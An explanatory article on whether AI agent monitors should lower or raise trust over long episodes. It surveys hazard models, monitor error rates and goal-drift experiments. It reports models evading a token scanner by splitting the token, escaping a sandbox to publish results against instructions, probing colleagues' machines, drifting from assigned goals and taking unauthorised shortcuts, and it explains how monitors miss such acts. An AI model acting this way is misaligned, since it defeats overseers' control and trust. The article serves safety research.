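# Should a monitor trust an AI agent less late in a long episode than early on?

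## What it means for a monitor to trust an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools. It opens files, runs commands or sends messages, reads what comes back, and then picks its next action. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Agents now work this way for hours or days, and nobody reads every action as it happens. Developers therefore use a second system, the monitor, which is often a language model too, to watch the agent. The monitor reads what the agent does and can flag an action, block it, or pause the agent until a person has looked. Designers of such systems have to decide, if only by default, how far the monitor should trust the agent and whether that trust should change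 between the start of a long run and its end.

### A coding agent on a 200-step task

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to replace the outdated database library in its billing program with a newer one. The agent may edit any file in the project and run the tests, but it may not touch the live customer database or send company data to outside services. The job takes 200 steps, where a step is one action by the agent and the result it gets back. At step 3, for example, the agent searches the code for calls to the old library and gets a list of 61 places. The whole run, from the first instruction to the agent's closing report, is one episode. A monitor reads each action before it takes effect, and can pause the agent and call an engineer.

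Two hundred steps is long for everyday use, but not extreme. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user request led to around ten actions on average, occasionally more than 100. Those figures exclude runs without a user present. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses models that may act for days or even weeks.

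Before each step, the agent's model reads its context, which contains the instructions, the earlier steps and their results. A long episode will outgrow the context's maximum size. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Suppose compaction happens at step 120 of the billing job, and the summary covers the library in full but omits the sentence about the live customer database. From step 121, the agent no longer has the text of that prohibition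 in its context.

The monitor doesn't have to read the same text as the agent. The monitor described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them.

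### Trust as a probability

Here, "trust" means the monitor's current probability that the agent is still doing the assigned task within its limits. This estimate concerns the whole episode so far, since an agent can leave its task through a series of steps that each look ordinary. In a real case described by OpenAI, a model under test was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server when a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked it. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them at run time, so that the token never appeared whole. OpenAI presents this as a sequence of individually acceptable steps. That is perhaps generous, because the model also wrote in its comments that it was getting round the scanner, and a monitor that read the comments could have caught it at a single step. A monitor that saw only tool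 calls would have had to infer the evasion from the sequence.

Some experimental evidence supports judging the sequence of steps rather than each step alone. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected agent runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the run as a whole served an end such as stealing data or deleting logs. They tested nine measures that score one step at a time, each with three different evaluator models. The best combination scored 73.49%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of good runs from bad. When a language model instead scored the runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the result was above 97% with all three evaluators. They also built a monitor that updates such scores after every step. It did well at catching departures from the task, but the runs in that test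 averaged 7.9 steps, so it is unclear how well it would work at step 150.

A trust estimate is also distinct from the probability that the next action will do harm, though the two are connected. Suppose that an agent still on its task takes an unacceptable action on 0.05% of steps, by honest mistake, and that an agent which has left its task does so on 5% of steps. (Both rates are invented.) A monitor with a trust estimate of 99% should then put the risk of the next action at

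0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.1%.

If the trust estimate falls to 90%, the same calculation gives about 0.55%. The agent is still very probably doing its job, but its next action is more than five times as risky.

### Next-step risk, cumulative risk and the ability to see faults

People who ask whether an agent becomes less trustworthy over a long episode may have any of three quantities in mind.

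Next-step risk is the probability that the next action is unacceptable, given everything seen so far. Statisticians who study the timing of failures call this a hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the concept to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. It defines the hazard at step *t* as the probability that the agent decides to stop and claim at that step, given that it has not done so earlier.

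Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one unacceptable action over the whole episode. It follows from the next-step risks. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the risks at each step, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an unacceptable action is the product of the chances of getting through each, and so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

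If the billing agent has a constant next-step risk of 0.1%, its cumulative risk is about 1% over 10 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Over 200 steps, the cumulative risk rises to about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), even though step 200 is no riskier than step 1.

| Step about to happen | Next-step risk | Cumulative risk, from step 1 through this step | Risk over this step and all that remain, if nothing has gone wrong yet |
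|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that, for this agent, an engineer who looks in at step 190 and knows that all is well has less to worry about than at the start, because less of the job remains. The 18% is therefore a good reason to monitor a 200-step episode more carefully than a 10-step one, but it doesn't justify watching the second half of the episode more carefully than the first.

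Constant risk is an assumption that the cumulative figure cannot confirm. An agent whose next-step risk rose evenly from 0.01% at step 1 to 0.19% at step 200 would also have a cumulative risk of 18%, but its last step would be 19 times as risky as its first. The cumulative risk would be the same if next-step risk fell evenly from 0.19% to 0.01%, with the first step then the riskiest.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant-risk model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should reach an 80% success rate only on tasks about a third as long. At a 0.1% risk per step, the billing agent would have a half-life of 693 steps and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 223 steps.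 Ord has since concluded that the risk instead declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on short and long tasks cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty, and a mixture of tasks that each carry a constant or even a rising risk can produce a curve that looks like falling risk. Most of the published numbers are about long tasks rather than late steps within a task.

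A monitor's ability to see faults can also change, even when the agent does not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one by one, including a clearly dangerous command planted partway through each session. The testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The late commands were no more dangerous than the early ones, so the testers had become worse at stopping them. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not vary with session length. The testers were working in a practice environment with no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, so the decline is more informative than the low starting rate.

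A clean step is one on which the monitor saw nothing wrong, but the monitor may have missed something. If a reviewer blocks only 5% of dangerous commands, a hundred clean steps are weak evidence that the agent did nothing dangerous.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it lets through an unacceptable action, and a false alarm, when it stops an acceptable one. Making a monitor stricter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic published both error rates for two settings of its Claude Code monitor. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, allows or flags each action. A slower stage then reasons through the flagged actions and allows those it judges harmless. The false-alarm rates below come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the miss rates come from 52 real actions in which the agent had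 gone beyond what its user wanted. The bottom three rows apply these rates to the billing agent, whose next-step risk is 0.1%, assuming for simplicity that the monitor checks all 200 actions and the agent continues after each block.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, per acceptable action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, per unacceptable action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Expected false alarms in 200 steps | 17 | 0.8 |
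| Chance that at least one unacceptable action gets through | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 6 |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but mistook something earlier in the session, such as the approval of a similar action, for consent to the new one.

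The harm from a miss is whatever damage the action does. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a production database, which the billing agent must not do. A false alarm delays the work. In Claude Code the delay is usually one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way; the system calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If every false alarm stopped the work until an engineer arrived, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per step would interrupt more than half of all 200-step episodes. False alarms can also cause misses, because an engineer who has dismissed five of them may dismiss a sixth alarm that is real.

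Delay is another drawback for a monitor that builds up evidence over many steps. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes such an alarm as a running score with a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the billing agent leaves its task at step 130 and the score crosses the threshold at step 170, the monitor catches the problem, but only after the agent has spent forty steps off task.

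The trust estimate helps the monitor strike that balance. Suppose the company judges an unacceptable action to be 500 times as bad as a needless pause. The monitor should then pause the agent whenever the chance that its next action is unacceptable exceeds about 0.2%. With the invented rates used earlier, that happens when the trust estimate drops below about 97%. The monitor should therefore allow an unremarkable action when the estimate is 99%, but hold the same action for a check when it is 90%.

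### A fixed estimate or a moving one

The company could set the trust estimate once, before the episode begins. It might test the agent on similar jobs, arrive at 99%, and use that figure for all 200 steps. The monitor would still judge every action, but if the agent opened a file of database passwords, the monitor would react the same way at step 150 as at step 5. Alternatively, the monitor could update the estimate during the episode, so that at step 150 the previous 149 steps would count for or against the agent.

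Recomputing trust makes sense only if the agent can change during an episode or if its conduct reveals something that the company did not know at the start. Researchers have described several ways an agent might change during an episode. In goal drift, an agent departs from the goal that its user set. Persona drift is a change in the character or manner that developers trained a model to show. Many-shot jailbreaking weakens a model's refusals by filling its context with many examples of compliance. It is an attack, but a long episode also fills the context with examples of the agent's own conduct. Trust should fall over an episode if such effects are strong and grow with length, but rise if clean steps are good evidence about the agent. The step count itself may instead carry almost no information, in which case a monitor should consider what has happened in the episode and ignore its length.

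## Three answers and the case for each

### Trust should fall with length

The main evidence for this view comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI was also allowing limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. In July it disclosed that the model had behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and that it had paused access.

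One incident involved a public benchmark that ranks methods of training a small language model by how few training steps they need. OpenAI had told the model attempting the benchmark to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its results. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

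OpenAI's explanation starts with persistence, which raises cumulative risk by giving a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. The hour in the sandbox suggests that next-step risk can also climb during an episode, even if the model's aims stay the same. A model that keeps trying after a refusal learns about the barrier from each attempt, so its twentieth attempt may be better aimed than its first. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

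The report's most direct support for falling trust is OpenAI's observation that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of the model). The billing agent would therefore be less likely to follow the ban on touching the live customer database at step 150 than at step 5, even if the ban is still in its context. OpenAI gives no figures for the decline and doesn't say at what length it begins.

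Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions, after which the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model has done so far, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Some readers will think that rating too low, because in one of the missed cases the model tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

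The success of the memory training makes a general rule harder to justify. If training can reduce the decline, its steepness depends on the model, and a discount that suited the early-summer model may be too harsh for its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes Astra as much harder to talk out of its restrictions than the previous model, including over longer trajectories, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. A developer may therefore get an agent that departs from its task less often but leaves fewer signs when it does.

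Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that forgetting was the underlying problem. Mowshowitz accepts that better memory may have helped somewhat, but argues that the model's goals were overriding its instructions. The report offers some support for this reading. When the model got around a scanner that had blocked it, it wrote in its comments that it was doing so, which a model that had forgotten the restriction would be unlikely to do. The GitHub submission is less clear, because the model had two conflicting instructions and may have lost track of the one from its user. On Mowshowitz's account, the danger arises when an instruction stands between the agent and its goal. That could happen as early as step 5, though a longer job will usually have more such moments.

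OpenAI's report contains no rule that lowers trust with each step. Anyone who wants such a rule has to assume that, for the agent in question, episode length predicts trouble well enough to be worth using. This is plausible for a model that tends to forget its instructions, especially if the monitor can't tell directly whether the agent still remembers them.

### A clean record should raise trust

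People who work with agents tend to give them more freedom over time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%, and Anthropic thinks this gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

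The figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those for whom the agent has worked well. This trust in the product also builds up over months, so a user with 750 good sessions has learned something about Claude Code in general but may know very little about whether today's run has gone wrong in the past few hours.

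Chen (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Trust Between AI Agents*, with AI agents instead of a person deciding whether to check. Four agents played a series of escape games. Each held one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escaped when one member volunteered the correct four-part password. An agent could pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password eliminated the volunteer, but if nobody volunteered in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that fixed when it would be right or wrong. Chen measured trust as how much less the model checked than it did when it had no memory of earlier games.

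With a partner who was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. Two smaller models changed much less.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory of earlier games | Checks per game, partner always right | Checks per game, partner wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
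| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The last column covers only games in which the partner answered correctly, so it shows how much suspicion remained. Chen concludes that trust returns more slowly than it forms. That holds for most of the capable models, but Sonnet checked no more after an early failure than with a perfect partner. The timing of failures also mattered. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner who had failed, compared with 24% when the two failures came several games apart.

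Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust its partner, did worst in every version of the game. In the versions where the partner sometimes failed, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen takes this as a warning against rules that require constant checking, and argues that overseers should aim for calibration, meaning trust that matches the partner's reliability. However, the game punishes hesitation with death, and indecision was the main cause of death for all six models. GPT-5.4 mini's results also make the link between trust and success less clear. It formed only weak trust, but with a reliable partner it scored higher than either Claude model, perhaps because it checked so little to begin with.

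The experiment is small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner, and trust built up across games rather than within one long task. Each escape also gave the players unusually strong evidence that their partner had answered correctly, because the team could escape only with a correct password. A monitor that sees nothing wrong at step 40 of the billing job has no comparable evidence.

Still, checking everything is a burden. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of those actions are probably harmless, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few substantial questions than about many small ones. Automated checking uses computing power instead of attention. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its expanded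 monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models. OpenAI limits this overhead by running lightweight detectors on everything and sending only suspicious activity to investigators that need more computing power. It has since extended this kind of monitoring to all tool use by Astra's customers, so an agent with a good record still goes through the lightweight check.

Several designs for agent systems let conduct change trust while the system runs. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, allow agents to earn trust through consistent compliance with policy, while Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, describe a policy under which authority grows slowly and a sharp drop in the agent's score cuts it at once. A third design, in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*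 (2026), shows how much a perfect record might be worth. For high-stakes decisions it takes the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. With *n* correct outcomes out of *n*, that comes to

trust = *n* / (*n* + 3.84),

or 72% after ten outcomes and 96% after a hundred. Only outcomes that someone outside the system has judged count towards the score. It fades towards 50% if no new outcomes arrive, with a half-life of 30 days, and an agent that moves to a new field starts again at 50%. So even a design that rewards a good record limits where and for how long the reward applies.

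### Length is the wrong variable

Suppose there are two copies of the billing agent. One is at step 150 and has read only the company's own code. The other is at step 12 and has just opened an outside software package's documentation, where an attacker has planted instructions to upload the customer database. A monitor that trusts agents less as their step count rises would watch the first agent more closely, while one that trusts agents more as they accumulate clean steps would watch the second more closely. The second rule gives the better answer here, but only by luck, since the planted text would be just as dangerous if the first agent read it at step 151.

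On the third view, a monitor should check what has entered the context and whether the work still matches the task. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies the same idea to an agent's authority, meaning what it may do and how independently. Authority should rest on evidence that is valid now and applies to present conditions. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions. If markets are then severely disrupted, the agent hasn't changed, but the tests are no longer good evidence of how it will perform. Its authority should shrink, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations that a person must approve, and can grow again when there is new evidence.

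By the same reasoning, if an engineer connects the billing agent's test environment to the live database at step 90, the first 89 clean steps are weak evidence that the agent should keep running database commands unattended. Shajari also argues that authority should not automatically survive a change to an agent's prompt, memory or tools. Compaction seems to be such a change. Shajari tested the scheme in software with a simulated broker, which shows that a system can enforce such rules but does not measure how often real agents need them.

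He and colleagues ask whether the run so far is still the one the user authorised. Their experiments suggest that seeing more of the run doesn't help a monitor that checks for the wrong thing. They tried existing safety monitors on runs that looked consistent with the task but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after the job was finished. Monitors that read one step, three steps or the full record all scored near zero at detecting these runs. Another monitor caught many of them, but it also flagged more than 96% of harmless runs, because it often treated careful double-checking as a fault. The researchers' own Role-Goal-Evidence monitor, which compares each run with its task, did better overall. It still struggled where nothing outside the agent shows whether the work is done, as in the analysis of financial documents.

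That difficulty is the main weakness of the third view, which requires information that a monitor may not have. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for example, does not receive the results that tools return, so it cannot see an instruction planted in them. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent. There are good reasons to keep hostile text away from the monitor, but the monitor may then have to judge an action without seeing what prompted it.

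### Where the views part

The three views disagree on four points.

| Disputed point | Trust should fall with length | A clean record should raise trust | Length is the wrong variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does next-step risk rise during an episode? | Yes, as instructions lose their hold and failed attempts teach the agent about its barriers | Usually not, because an unreliable agent tends to show itself early | Only after particular events |
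| Does length or content drive the risk? | Length, or something that reliably grows with it | Mostly the agent's own reliability | Content |
| What does a clean record prove? | Little about steps in a much longer context | A good deal, if the monitor would have noticed faults | Something about similar actions under similar conditions |
| Does the monitor see equally well late on? | Possibly not, which is another reason for caution | It has to, or late clean steps count for less | Yes, if it knows the task and what the agent has read |

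OpenAI's report describes incidents without giving the number of steps that went well before each one, so it can't show whether the risk at the next step rises as an episode goes on. Ord's later conclusion that risk declines during a task would support the second view, but Zhao's objection to it still stands. The most helpful evidence would be a record of when agents first go wrong within the same kind of task.

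Length and content are hard to separate because longer episodes bring in more material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step of the billing job has a 0.5% chance of bringing hostile text into the context, where it stays, and that next-step risk is 0.1% for an agent that has read no such text and 2% for one that has. The chance that the agent has met hostile text is 5% after 10 steps and 61% after 190, so average next-step risk rises from about 0.19% to about 1.27%, even though length itself does no harm. A monitor that can't see what the agent has read should therefore grow more cautious with every step, while one that can see it should respond to the text and disregard the step count. Researchers can test whether length or content raises the risk by padding an episode with harmless material, or by putting the suspect material into a short one.

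A clean record's value as evidence depends on which faults the monitor would have noticed. Chen's players learned from escapes, which only correct answers could produce, but a monitor's clean steps may include faults it missed. The record must also be relevant to the next action. A hundred correct edits to the billing code are good evidence about edit 101, but much weaker evidence about the agent's first database command.

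The performance of the automated check that Anthropic tested held steady in long sessions, but it was checking for clearly dangerous commands, and a slow departure from the task is harder to detect. OpenAI's newer monitor has the added difficulty of reading a trajectory that grows with every step. If a language model acting as an agent recalls its instructions less reliably in a long run, a language model monitoring that run may have the same problem.

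## Goal drift: do agents abandon their instructions over long tasks?

### The trading experiment

Much of the research on goal drift goes back to a simulation in which a language model managed an investment fund (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*). The model had one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented a quarter of trading. The agent received a budget and a list of stocks, some of which served its goal while the rest served a rival goal, such as maximising profit. It then came under pressure to pursue the rival goal, through news articles reporting that the fund was struggling or its competitors were thriving, and through complaints from investors. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. If it switched to the rival goal anyway, it began to receive articles praising the new direction.

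The agent's purchases showed which goal it was following, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what it said about itself. They ran the agent without pressure first, as a baseline, and then calculated

drift score = share of budget spent on the assigned goal in the baseline run − the same share in the test run.

In the paper's example, an agent spends 80% of its budget on the assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, which gives a score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1, and an agent that does better under pressure scores 0. The score covers all purchases up to a given step, so it is a poor guide to risk at the next step. If an agent switches goals at step 10 and then behaves the same way every quarter, its score will keep rising until the end.

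The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds to vary the messages between runs. When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value, so forgetfulness is probably not the whole explanation. Drift nearly disappeared under stronger instructions, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one completely.

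The stronger wording helped less when the agent had to pursue the rival goal for a while and then return to its own. In this version, the agent made profits until the fund reached $5 billion and was then supposed to cut emissions and sell its shares in heavy emitters. The models drifted more after longer periods of profit-making. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. Some of those runs began with 64 steps of profit-making, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). In the hardest setting, however, it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

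To test whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replies. This points to pattern-matching, a form of in-context learning in which the model continues whatever its context shows it doing. They consider the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test can also overstate drift, because a model that copies the random strings can't operate its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted the rival goal.

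### Newer models resist pressure but can inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment between December 2025 and February 2026. They scored the agent's current portfolio at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a drift score of zero. Over 30 steps of pressure, every newer model showed essentially no drift. Older models had also done well in this test under strict instructions like the ones used here, but GPT-4o mini, which the team ran for comparison, still drifted.

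The team then had the newer models take over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The original goal was still in the instructions, and each new model had ten steps to return to it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, mostly continued in the wrong direction. All the models took over the same run, so some of this effect may be specific to that run. But a second kind of takeover, from a run in which GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps, caused problems for even more models.

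| Model | Returned to zero drift after taking over a run under pressure | Returned to zero drift after taking over a run with a temporary goal | Adopted a new goal when researchers edited its instructions | Followed its instructions over a conflicting user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
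| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Usually | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No | Third most often |

Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Many of the other models named the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the entire budget. More charitably, the models may have been too literal; in one run, Qwen wrote that it had no explicit order to sell. Either way, a monitor that reads only new actions would see correct purchases while the portfolio still held the wrong stocks. Similarly, the billing agent could open a connection to the live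 customer database, realise its mistake and never use the connection again, but leave it open.

In the goal-reversal test, each model spent 15 steps pursuing profit, as instructed, before the researchers changed its goal to emissions. The misleading example in this test was the model's own earlier behaviour, which had been correct at the time. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A monitor that used the first 15 steps as its standard for normal behaviour would have found nothing unusual about the models that failed.

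The table's last column concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's messages. The results are discouraging for any company hoping to screen agents for drift with a quick test of whether they obey this rule. Qwen obeyed it more often than most models but readily inherited drift, while the Gemini models rarely obeyed it but resisted ordinary pressure.

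Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of how ill they were. Drift was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, out of all the pairs that could have been. Most models kept to the goal over 45 steps of pressure, but standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. Models inherited less drift than in the trading test. Only Qwen remained noticeably off course after taking over a run under pressure, and only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a temporary goal. The team suspects that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Some departures from this goal may be for the better, but a monitor that checks whether an agent is following its instructions would still have to report them.

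A later experiment suggests that the wording of a handover strongly affects whether a model continues earlier harmful behaviour. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios. When Rodríguez Salgado added a sentence requiring behaviour consistent with the earlier strategy, the rates rose to 96%, 91% and 100% respectively. With a harmless history, the same sentence produced unsafe choices at most 8% of the time. The test involved a single decision with reasoning switched off, so the figures may not carry over to a working agent. Still, someone writing a handover note might naturally include "carry on as before", which could be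 dangerous if nobody has checked the earlier work.

### Length, pressure and forgotten rules

GPT-5 mini resisted pressure in the trading test, but the same research group found a coding task in which it eventually broke its instruction in every run. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 requests in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one case, the instruction was to put speed first and skip a repeated security check, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction in all ten runs at first, but broke it in all ten by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

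The researchers shuffled the requests between runs, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise. But by the ninth request the agent had also read many more comments, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of length. Some engineers would agree with how GPT-5 mini handled the security check. Grok Code Fast 1's behaviour is harder to defend, because it followed comments arguing against privacy and exported user records without anonymising them.

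Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, separated the effect of length from other causes more cleanly and put no pressure on the agent. In their tests, a user sets a task with a safety rule, such as that the agent must ask before deleting any email. After some harmless conversation about other things, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

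| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule about twelve times as often when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Either condition alone did no harm. A "long" history was only about 6,000 tokens spread over 56 to 160 turns, so the agents were far from filling their context windows. With Qwen3.5-4B, software that found the relevant rule and showed it to the agent again cut violations from 31.1% to 4.3%, while a reminder that left the model to find the rule itself cut them only to 28.0%. These results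 fit OpenAI's experience that training a model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer.

Compaction can remove the rule altogether, as it did with the billing agent's database ban. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), summaries tend to preserve firm, widely shared prohibitions but lose the softer rules that apply to one deployment. The paper recommends "pinning" such rules, or keeping them out of the material the system summarises. Pinning only works if someone has written the rule down in a form the software can quote.

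Summaries can also help, because they leave out bad examples. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) finds that when one model replaces another between sessions, the new model picks up the old one's patterns of action. A factual summary of the earlier work limits this. The safest handover would therefore probably keep the rules word for word and drop the step-by-step record of the previous agent's actions.

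Agents also overstep when nobody is pressing them and before their instructions have had time to fade. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered a legitimate route and a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The most common fault was looking at data beyond what the task allowed, which peaked between 20% and 50% of the way through. Doing more than the user had asked peaked at 60% to 80%, and using forbidden tools peaked later still. The timing partly reflects the task design, because the researchers planted the temptations in the results of earlier, legitimate steps. Agents also naturally collect information before acting on it. Even so, a monitor that relaxed during the first half of an episode would be less likely to catch the most common fault.

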